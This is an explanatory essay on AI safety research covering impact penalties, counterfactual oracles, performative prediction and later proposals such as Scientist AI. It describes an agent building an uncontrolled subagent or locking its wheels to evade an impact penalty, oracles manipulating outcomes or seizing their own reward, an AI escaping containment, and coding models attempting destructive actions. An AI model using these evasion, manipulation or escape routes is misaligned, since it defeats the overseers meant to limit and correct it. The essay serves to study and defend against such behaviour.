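With the stepwise baseline, the robot never receives a penalty for doing nothing, because the two states being compared are identical. It therefore only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns before acting. During those turns, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability stays the same. After that, the robot does nothing forever, and the subagent can do whatever it likes.

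Simulating several steps ahead doesn't always close this loophole. The subagent could follow a rule of preserving the first robot's abilities while that robot behaves as the simulation assumes, and acting freely once the robot does anything else. A reader pointed out that this trick fails if the simulation assumes inaction, since the real robot is also doing nothing. Armstrong agreed, and argued that the penalty then works like one with the original inaction baseline, which subagents can get around only partly. The version of AUP that passed all five gridworld tests simulated inaction, so the complete loophole applies more directly to the one-step penalty used in SafeLife.

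Even with the inaction baseline, a subagent can take routes that the penalty would deter the first robot from taking. Suppose the robot starts eight steps from the red button, and rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. The auxiliary goal is then worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the robot takes a short cut that passes next to the red button, the value rises to 0.9, and the penalty before weighting is 0.47. If the subagent takes the short cut instead, the first robot is still eight steps away and there is no penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to build a subagent it can't fully control, because if the subagent obeyed orders to press the red button, the first robot could use it to get the reward sooner and would be penalized.

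The subagent is still limited, because the penalty would change if it pressed the red button or if the first robot could benefit by waiting for it to do so. Armstrong described the result as a move from AUP, which limits an agent's ability to change certain things, to twenty billion questions, which limits actual changes to them. Twenty billion questions, the older measure, counts a change no matter which machine causes it, so an agent gains less by passing the work to another machine.

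A penalty for losing ability is harder to avoid. If the first robot gives its legs to a subagent that has none, the first robot can no longer reach the red button, and its measured ability drops. Armstrong therefore thought that subagents undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so an agent has to keep its measured ability from rising or falling, which is harder but sometimes possible. He compared this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card, so that more money is always available.

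In a companion post titled *Appendix*, Armstrong showed that a powerful subagent could adjust the first agent's penalty by promising to do something if the first agent ever asks. The first agent never asks, but being able to ask is enough to set its measured ability at the required level. An agent can also evade the penalty without a subagent. If a robot locks its wheels so that it can't turn towards the red button, it can drive past without appearing to gain any ability to press it.

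Armstrong found these tricks by reasoning about small examples, not by watching a trained agent discover them. They are still a serious objection to using AUP on a very capable AI, which could satisfy more constraints at once than a person designing a gridworld can. In the comments, one reader concluded that a robust measure would have to include specific facts about its environment, such as who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

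In late February 2020, Turner also proposed penalizing the agent only for increases in its ability to do its own task, instead of for changes in its ability to achieve auxiliary goals. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, so a subagent that kept it from doing better would defeat the purpose. But this version gives up much of the protection against side effects. Breaking a vase unrelated to the task, for example, adds no penalty because it doesn't make the agent better at the task. Armstrong replied that doing nothing still cancels the penalty, and that an agent could time the construction so that pausing and continuing had equal value at every step. Turner accepted that this problem remained but expected a better design to solve it.

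### Turner's later doubts

Turner had been collecting objections to his own field since at least 2019, when he opened a forum thread on the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One reply suggested that a good impact measure would need as much human input as teaching an AI human values, in which case designers could teach it those values and do without the measure. Another argued that negative real-world side effects are too complex to capture, even if a penalty works in toy models.

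In 2020, he was still fairly optimistic about ordinary systems, giving a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents were less capable than people. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe existed. He also recognised that a good formula wouldn't be enough if many groups could build powerful AI, because the first to weaken the penalty too far, or leave it out, could cause the disaster the others had avoided. By then, he valued the research mainly as a way to think more clearly about impact.

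He later became more doubtful about both parts of his work. He wrote that low-impact research had not yet mattered for advanced AI, and he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He thought research on power-seeking was better than nothing but found it hard to imagine that it would be what made AI safe.

Turner also attached a warning to his old posts on AUP because they treat a reward function as a description of what an agent wants, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception. In his later view, a reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and the network may end up with goals quite different from maximising that signal. The AUP formula shows which behaviour would earn the most reward after the penalty, but an agent trained with it might learn to avoid breaking things in the training environments without learning any general aversion to gaining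 power.

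## What became of the counterfactual oracle in later work on safe predictors?

Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted a predictor with no incentive to choose answers for their effects. Later researchers kept this aim but mostly replaced the random erasure with other methods. Several cite the oracle paper as a source. The most ambitious newer proposal, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, takes its stated inspiration from other work.

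### The oracle as a causal diagram

Tom Everitt and other researchers at DeepMind analysed the counterfactual oracle in two 2019 papers, both of which cite Armstrong for the design. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decision, the things it can affect and its reward. An arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the world if the answer can change what happens, and from the world to the reward if the reward depends on what happens.

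*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) asks which parts of such a diagram an agent would benefit from controlling. An agent has an "intervention incentive" on some variable X if

max V(π, c) > max V(π)

Here π is the agent's decision rule, c is a change to how X behaves, and V is the expected total reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows this incentive only if a chain of arrows still leads from X to the reward after the analyst removes any information that is useless for the decision.

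An ordinary oracle has the incentive and also the means to act on it. The counterfactual oracle never has both at once:

| | Can the answer change the world? | Does the reward depend on the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the counterfactual oracle as two copies of one world. People read the oracle's answer only in the actual copy, and its reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. The researchers expected this kind of solution to help with incentive problems in many other settings. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has over a variable if it can influence its utility through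 that variable. The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive over the state of the world, whether or not people read its answer.

The diagrams therefore support the design only if they include every relevant arrow. They have no arrow from the answer to the scoring machine. If the oracle could tamper with the scorer, a correct diagram would need that arrow, and the incentive to manipulate would return. The method also assumes a perfectly rational agent that considers only what its decision causes, so it can't represent the bargains between separate oracles that critics described in 2019. *Understanding Agent Incentives* presents its result as a neat way to recover earlier findings. The result makes the design's assumptions easier to see but adds no evidence that a real system would meet them.

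### Two predictors with the same training record

One of those assumptions concerns ordinary supervised learning. According to Everitt and colleagues, a system that learned from outcomes it couldn't affect will keep acting as if its answers have no effect, even after people start to use them. In a 2023 forum post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes argue that training doesn't determine whether the system will behave this way.

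An oracle trained on historical data, where no outcome depended on its predictions, could learn either of two rules. It could predict what will really happen, including any effect of its own answer, or what would happen if it gave no answer. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine which one it learns. The rules differ only once people read the predictions. The company in Armstrong's test makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast. For that company, the first rule gives 10.5, the forecast that comes true because it is made public, and the second gives 6.

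Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing what to answer, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They treat this as separate from which world the oracle describes. A person can say who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman while choosing the answer that will impress friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, yet choose its words for their effect on real readers. Rubi and Johannes therefore conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind. They name Armstrong's proposal as a special case of a counterfactual oracle, in which the counterfactual is that the prediction stays hidden.

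Consequence-blindness doesn't remove every difficulty either. A blind oracle that predicts the real world may infer that the world contains an oracle without identifying that oracle as itself. To predict that oracle's answer, it has to model an oracle that models another oracle, and so on. This could still end in a self-fulfilling forecast, though the oracle wouldn't have chosen the forecast for its effects. Designers could stop the regress by having the oracle predict as if a much simpler oracle, which gives fixed probabilities, were in its place.

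Other counterfactuals might be safer than hiding the oracle's answer, but they are harder to use. If the oracle describes a world where it doesn't exist, people in that world have a reason to build another and ask it the same question. If it describes a world where nobody can build oracles, that world may be too different from ours. Such a world might still produce useful research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. Designers also can't train for this counterfactual, because they can hide the answer to a random question but can't move the question into a world without oracles.

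Critics had already pointed out in 2019 that hiding one oracle's forecast does little if others stay public. Rubi and Johannes add that the oracles may then settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, and each oracle takes account of the other's forecast. With the figures for Armstrong's company, if p and q are the two forecasts and people react to whichever one they can see, the best answers are

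p = 4.2 + 0.6q and q = 4.2 + 0.6p

The only solution is p = q = 10.5. Two counterfactual oracles would therefore give the same self-fulfilling forecast as one ordinary oracle.

Rubi and Johannes put more hope in myopia, their term for considering each prediction separately, as Armstrong's episodic oracle does. They thought it was probably necessary for safety and might be nearly sufficient. They also thought training might usually produce it, but they didn't know how to make that more likely.

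### When more than one forecast would come true

Researchers now call a prediction that changes its own outcome performative. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson, who also co-wrote the 2023 forum post, writes that concern about such predictions from oracle AI began with Armstrong and O'Rorke, and that Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term and a more rigorous treatment in 2020. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the underlying puzzle back to a debate of the 1920s to 1950s about whether anyone can predict social events in public. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it.

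Often, several predictions would be correct. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and she and her investors react to the answer. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate, because the first would discourage them and the second would encourage them. A forecast of 80% would also be accurate, but a slightly different forecast would push the chance of success away from 80%.

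The table uses Heitzig's formula for how people react. The last column, which is not in his paper, gives the average squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

| Forecast | Chance of success once people read it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Predictions of 90% and 10% score equally well, but the founder would care a great deal which one the predictor gave. A predictor that can choose between them has influence over her company, and its designers never decided how it should use that influence.

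The best scores also go to inaccurate forecasts. A forecast of 0% leads to a 5% chance of success, but it scores better than the accurate forecast of 10% because failure has become easier to predict. Proper scoring rules give better average scores when the outcome is more certain, so a predictor that can influence events can improve its score by making them more certain. Its best-scoring forecast may also stop being accurate once people have read it. Hudson identifies both effects as risks.

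Training doesn't have to reward this influence directly for a predictor to use it. Hudson lists four ways it could arise:

- A model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets may keep the systems that score best, including those that score well by influencing events.
- A model trained on historical data may start to use its influence when it reaches a setting where it has some.
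- Developers may build powerful models by a method other than the usual gradual adjustment of a network.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy lets people read every answer. A decision-maker asks what would happen under each action she could take, then chooses one. If forecasts affect the outcome only through her choice, a forecast that assumes a particular action doesn't change what happens once she takes that action. But the forecaster can still influence which action she chooses by giving false forecasts for some of them.

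Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, she chooses B, and its average score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove a single forecaster's incentive to lie if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

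Hudson's method uses at least two forecasters and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's own:

score of forecaster i = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) for the other forecasters

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, and pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the action taken. The scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses. For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

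In the example, suppose one forecaster says A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The decision-maker believes the 50% and chooses A. The liar's ordinary score averages −0.92 and the honest forecaster's averages −0.69, so subtracting the rival's score from each leaves the liar with about −0.22 and the honest forecaster with about +0.22. If both lie about A, she chooses B and both score zero. But either could then gain about 0.22 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. A forecaster also gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable plan, because that improves both ordinary scores equally.

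Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, the decision-maker takes the action she prefers in every equilibrium, and all forecasts about that action are honest. An equilibrium here is a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. No other scoring has this property. The basic proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and even then their forecasts about actions she doesn't take may be wrong. In a small test environment, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than training that only took away the incentive to manipulate.

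Users don't lose any answers with this method, as they do with erasure. But it protects against a narrower danger. The startup's investors could react to a forecast in ways that aren't on the founder's list of actions. The method also doesn't cover the case Armstrong started from, in which an oracle gets the maximum reward if someone releases it. An oracle that could take control of its own score would gain from doing so, whatever its rival had predicted.

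### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that predictions influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He wants to remove the oracle's choice among the forecasts that would come true. He cites Armstrong and O'Rorke for the idea of an AI that only answers questions, but he rejects counterfactual questions as a solution. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if nobody gives a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. Once the founder reads that answer, the chance falls to about 31%. In his view, the answer describes the wrong world, because she always knew she would read it.

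His oracle gives a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set has to match everything that could happen if people accepted the answer, including if they narrowed it down and acted on only part of it. If C is the set and f(C′) is the probability that results when people act on a smaller set C′, the condition is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. To find it, one starts with no answer, which gives 40%. Announcing 40% gives 31%, which adds 31% to the set. The next step adds the reactions to 31% alone and to both numbers together, and the process continues until the set stops changing. The Knaster–Tarski theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set exists.

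For the startup, the result contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated reactions that start from 40% lead towards the pessimistic forecast. Another version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast from the beginning and produces a range of 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information. Each rule fully determines the oracle's answer, but the designers have to choose which rule to use.

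The method gives a simpler result if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and a range never provokes a reaction that none of its individual values would provoke. The answer is then an interval from the outcome without a forecast to the public forecast that repeated reactions lead to. For Armstrong's company, the interval would run from the counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5.

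Heitzig leaves open how a system would learn people's reactions to answers it never gives, since it observes only what follows the answers it does give. He states in a footnote that an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, helped produce the text, and he takes responsibility for the content.

### Scientist AI and where its ideas came from

In February 2025, Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without having goals of its own. Their paper cites the FHI oracle papers as precedent and discusses the risks of oracles. A team led by LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a fuller account in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) calls a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its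 predictions bring about.

That phrase would also describe the aim of the counterfactual oracle, but the 2026 paper instead credits the "counter-factual disconnection" approach of Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, as an inspiration. Its history of oracles cites the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom as an attempt to contain an AI that is already superintelligent.

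Babcock and colleagues consider an AI that may already want to escape, copy itself or deceive its testers. They recommend several different barriers, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, along with hidden tripwires and strict limits on the messages the AI can send. Every major software-isolation product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Cutting the internet connection wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still interfere with the tests or alter the hardware. They see containment as a way to test an AI while developing other safety properties, not as a permanent solution.

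The three approaches separate an AI from the effects of its answers at different points:

| | Starting point | What keeps the AI from gaining through its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Containment guidelines | A finished AI that may have dangerous goals | Barriers, monitoring and limits on messages |
| Counterfactual oracle | An oracle that wants a reward for the present question | Only unread answers earn a reward |
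| Disinterested predictor | A predictor that has not yet been trained | Training never uses the effects of its own answers |

Bengio and colleagues say their main departure from earlier work is training the AI inside the box, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The disinterested predictor, like the counterfactual oracle, keeps the effects of published answers out of the training signal. Bengio and colleagues credit Babcock and his co-authors, so this resemblance is not evidence of direct influence.

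### How the disinterested predictor would learn

The design first changes the form of the training data. Ordinary text mixes facts with claims, wishes and lies, and a system that learns to imitate it may also pick up human goals. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label most text as something a person said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about the Earth in 2025, without treating the claim as true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as observed facts.

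The predictor then has to explain why people said what they did. For each claim, it must consider the possibility that the person made the claim because it is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question, and the predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after updating a general prior on all the data.

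Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects them to cause. This also rules out saving several versions of a model and keeping the one that made the best forecasts after release. Developers can record what happened after release, but they may use those records only as ordinary data for a later training run.

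Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the disinterested predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so none of its answers have to be erased and its users don't have to wait for results. But it can't learn from new events until the next training run. Its earlier answers may have influenced some of the data in that run, though the design doesn't reward the predictor for this.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test for consequence-invariance, based on swapping possible futures that are equally likely beforehand. In one example, a value moves a step left or right along a line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could move the value towards 5 by favouring "right" below 5 and "left" above it. The test requires forecasts on one side of zero to mirror those on the other. If the predictor favours "right" at 3, it must favour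 "left" at −3, which leads away from 5, so it can't steer the value towards 5 from every position.

The same test would permit a predictor that steers towards zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also acknowledges that the property would be hard to check by observing a system's answers.

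### Forecasts that take their own effects into account

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the disinterested predictor has to answer questions about the effects of its own published forecasts. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x. The "do" means the predictor treats publication as an action from outside, so the forecast doesn't count as evidence about anything that happened earlier. For the startup, 10%, 80% and 90% all satisfy the equation. The predictor only reports what each forecast would lead to, and the Scaffold chooses one by written rules that people can inspect. The Scaffold might, for example, prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers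 his smallest set as a rule for this step, though he notes that the Scaffold releases one answer and his method produces a range.

This is a partial reply to the underspecification argument. The predictor would be trained on questions about the effects of forecasts, so it wouldn't encounter such effects for the first time after release. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations where a forecast changes the outcome and adding the results to the data. It is an empirical question whether the system would generalise correctly from these small cases to forecasts that move a national economy.

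The design also includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate whether an answer would make a specified harm more likely. It compares the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, with and without the answer. Suppose the risk of harm is 1% if the system gives no answer and 2% if it answers. The log-odds then rise by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The system as a whole therefore takes account of consequences, and people have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

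### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into bands by their training error. R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the theorem would give no guarantee.

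The proof takes a few lines of algebra if we assume that a limit C exists, so the argument for safety depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

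They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1%. Neural networks often apply one learned rule to many cases, so a system that had learned to underestimate a certain kind of harm might do so every time.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful effects, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. This addresses the incentive that worried Armstrong, but training might still find a dangerous predictor more easily for some other reason, which is the inner alignment problem that critics raised about the oracle. The theorem includes that possibility in C without showing how large C is. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Finding dangerous predictors could show that an estimate of R was too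 low, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R was small.

The safety argument also needs the ideal Bayesian predictor to be safe under the guardrail. Many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add too much, so designers have to check or assume that this doesn't happen. The guarantee leaves out several further dangers:

- The predictor may honestly underestimate a harm because it lacks data or computing power.
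- People may misuse an honest predictor or try to trick it with hostile questions.
- Someone may choose the data or the prior so that even the ideal predictor leads to harm.
- People may use the predictor to build an agent that acts in the world.
- Several predictors may influence one another, as counterfactual oracles can.

The 2026 paper describes requirements for a system, not a working one. It lists what the software must achieve when separating facts from claims but gives no complete algorithm for that step. It also assumes, without testing, that a predictor trained this way would understand language about as well as current language models. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from unlabelled text. Bengio and colleagues do suggest retraining one on labelled data to test whether the method makes it safer and more accurate.

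## Why have developers made so little use of either idea?

The evidence that AI companies make little use of impact penalties or counterfactual oracles is indirect. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rulebook isn't a complete account of the company's training methods. A company could therefore use an impact penalty without mentioning it in its public documents.

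OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", but the rule includes no baseline state and no numerical measure of impact. OpenAI later described this guidance as a list of considerations to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, would be such a rule.

Google DeepMind, where Krakovna and her colleagues developed relative reachability, also emphasises other methods. The abstract of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. Developers first try to build an aligned model, using robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. They then use monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the model is still misaligned. An abstract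 shows a research programme's main priorities, though not every method.

Researchers still cite both proposals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions Armstrong and Levinstein among those who measure impact from a baseline, but uses its own baseline to judge performance rather than impact. The later work that cites the counterfactual oracle consists of causal analysis, small experiments and proposals such as Scientist AI. OpenAI states its rule on side effects without explaining why it chose the rule over a penalty, so the reasons developers have made little use of either idea have to be inferred.

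### Impact measures outside gridworlds

One likely reason is that the methods are hard to apply in realistic settings. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, writes that impact measures give clear guidance on safety but work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. He says the main difficulty is observing the environment. The measures compare states of the environment, so the agent has to know which state it is in, but an agent working on the internet sees only a few pages and files at a time. He adds that researchers have done little work on impact measures for agents that see only part of their environment.

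Naiff and Goel had made a similar criticism in 2023. They wanted researchers to reformulate the existing measures for an agent with an imperfect model of the world, then test whether the measures still worked as that model improved. An agent that learns more about the world may stop agreeing with people about what counts as a large impact. They compared this to a person who loses religious faith and no longer sees private blasphemy as serious. They found very little research on this problem, which they considered as important as choosing the baseline or the deviation measure.

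Osogami proposes that regulators instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. If sequences of up to 99 actions have proved to be very low-risk, for example, regulators could treat a sequence of 100 as low-risk too. Nobody has to observe the state of the world, because the agent's actions are easy to record.

He assumes that single actions are harmless in normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. This is doubtful for software. Deleting everything in a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary files, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of someone's work. OpenAI similarly warns in the system card, or safety document, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide a command that destroys data. Limiting the number of actions therefore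 doesn't remove the need to know what state the agent is acting on.

Software also makes some of the technical problems easier to solve. A coding agent can stay inactive by issuing no commands, and developers can copy a folder, run the agent on the copy and compare the two afterwards. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) mentions a test environment called AppWorld that does something close to this. It contains nine simulated applications and checks the final state of their databases, including for changes that the task didn't require.

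Developers could train an agent with a simple impact penalty in such an environment, although the penalty would miss effects outside the copied files. The technical limits are therefore a good explanation for why developers have made little use of impact penalties in robots and in agents with access to the whole internet, but a weaker one for agents that work inside a single project.

### Learning from human feedback

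Another likely reason is that developers found a way to discourage unwanted behaviour without defining it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Naiff and Goel suggested using this method to teach a model about impact. People would rate the impact of its actions, and a separate classifier would learn to predict their ratings. This would give the model a rough measure of impact that matched human intuition, without anyone having to write a formula or choose billions of variables.

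Armstrong himself later gave a reason to doubt that impact could be measured without reference to human values, in a 2021 post cited by Naiff and Goel. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so the planets will follow noticeably different orbits in a billion years. If impact depends on how much mass has moved, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. The measure has to reflect that people care more about human lives than about distant changes in orbits. If designers have to teach an AI this much about human values, a separate impact penalty is less attractive.

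Even so, Naiff and Goel think that impact should be easier to teach than a full set of values. People who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is important. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact. If two people rate the impact of an action differently, the AI can use the higher rating:

d(A, B) = max(d(A), d(B))

Here d(A) and d(B) are the two people's ratings. If one person gives an action 2 out of 10 and another gives it 7, the AI treats it as a 7. Overestimating impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. But with millions of people, somebody is likely to give almost any action a high rating, so the AI might do nothing. Designers would need to decide whose objections count.

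Naiff and Goel regard ChatGPT as an early example of their approach because its developers trained it to decline certain conversations, such as playing a romantic partner, which is its equivalent of doing nothing. The comparison is loose, since declining doesn't involve measuring any change in the world. They also acknowledge that users had found many ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, and that a model might learn to manipulate a check on its impact.

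Human feedback replaces only part of what an impact penalty was meant to do, because people who rate an action can object only to effects they notice or expect. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses the AI's own predictions, so in principle it could count a harm that no human rater had foreseen.

Human feedback is also difficult to combine with a counterfactual oracle. It rewards a model for how people react to its answers, which gives the model a reason to influence them. Armstrong designed the oracle to avoid this incentive. The first stage of training a language model, before people rate its answers, is closer to his design, because the model learns to predict text that people have already written and that its predictions can't change. This resemblance isn't evidence that the oracle paper influenced language models.

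### What users want from an assistant

Both designs also conflict with what companies sell. OpenAI lists helpfulness and freedom for users first among its general principles. It says that asking for confirmation at every step of a complex task is impractical, so "an effective assistant must sometimes act autonomously".

In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant proposes flights, a three-night hotel stay and a $4,000 budget, and asks for approval before booking anything. An impact penalty would discourage each booking unless designers set up one of Armstrong and Levinstein's exemptions for every task.

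A counterfactual oracle would also have to hide some of its answers. If each answer had a 1% chance of being erased, a service that answered a million questions a day would withhold about 10,000 answers. Many everyday requests, such as to rewrite a letter or explain a legal term, have no later result that a program could use to score the answer.

These conflicts give companies a commercial reason to prefer other methods. But this is an inference from what companies offer, and it doesn't show that any company considered the two designs and rejected them because of customer demand.

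### The people and the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, too late to explain most of the neglect. By then, other groups had led the research on side effects for years, and Armstrong had moved to different questions. In 2020, he was writing about "model splintering", or what happens to an AI's concepts when it replaces one imperfect model of the world with another, and his work on concept extrapolation continued in the same direction. Naiff and Goel use the term "model splintering" for their worry that an AI's understanding of impact might change as it learns.

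Turner also lost confidence in low-impact research. The departure of leading researchers probably slowed progress, but they may have left partly because the methods' remaining problems were so hard.

### When agents do more than users want

Side effects became a practical problem for developers as models began to work for longer without supervision. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing safety tests hadn't detected. OpenAI explained that such models' persistence helps them solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

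OpenAI used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's behaviour on long tasks. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more information and control before restoring limited access. These measures detect and correct unwanted behaviour without a general definition of impact.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec already contained rules for agents. Under these rules, the assistant and the user must agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. Several of the rules deal with problems that also arose in research on impact penalties:

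| Problem for an impact penalty | OpenAI's rule for agents |
|---|---|
| The penalty discourages changes that the user wants. | The user approves acceptable side effects, such as spending money. |
| The agent makes a change that it can't undo. | The agent prefers reversible methods and, where needed, makes backups or tests a plan first. |
| The agent builds another agent to avoid its limits. | The agent needs authorisation to create others, and they must stay within the same scope. |
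| Doing nothing may be harmful in the middle of a task. | The agent prepares for a sudden shutdown before it takes an irreversible step. |

The similarities don't show that OpenAI took its rules from this research, and the rules leave far more to the model's judgement than a formula would. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends showing the user a list of the newsletters first, and archiving the emails so the user can recover them. OpenAI notes that even generating text can use up a user's time and money. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2012 about the electrical activity in an AI's circuits. A formula needs a way to ignore such trivial effects, whereas OpenAI relies on the model to recognise that they are trivial.

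Written rules work only if the model follows them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow theirs, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Critics of the counterfactual oracle described the same problem, and replacing a formula with instructions doesn't remove it.

OpenAI has also used rewards to prevent particular side effects. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had made edits while the model was working. During training, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The problem resembles interference in the Sushi environment, but OpenAI identified the unwanted behaviour before training against it. That works for known side effects, while an impact penalty was supposed to cover unknown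 ones too.

Another method is to restrict what the agent can do. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI describes default settings that turn off network access and limit file edits to the current workspace. These limits are a form of boxing because they don't depend on the model's goals. Users can loosen them when a task requires it, and an agent can still damage files inside its workspace.

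### New uses in 2026

Some researchers have brought parts of the earlier work to language-model agents. Kovalenko and Redchych, who cite Krakovna and colleagues as earlier researchers on side effects, built a simulated office in which every tool has a label for what it does to the world. There are four labels:

- A "pure" tool only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday.
- A "read" tool looks up information, such as a list of emails.
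- A "write" tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
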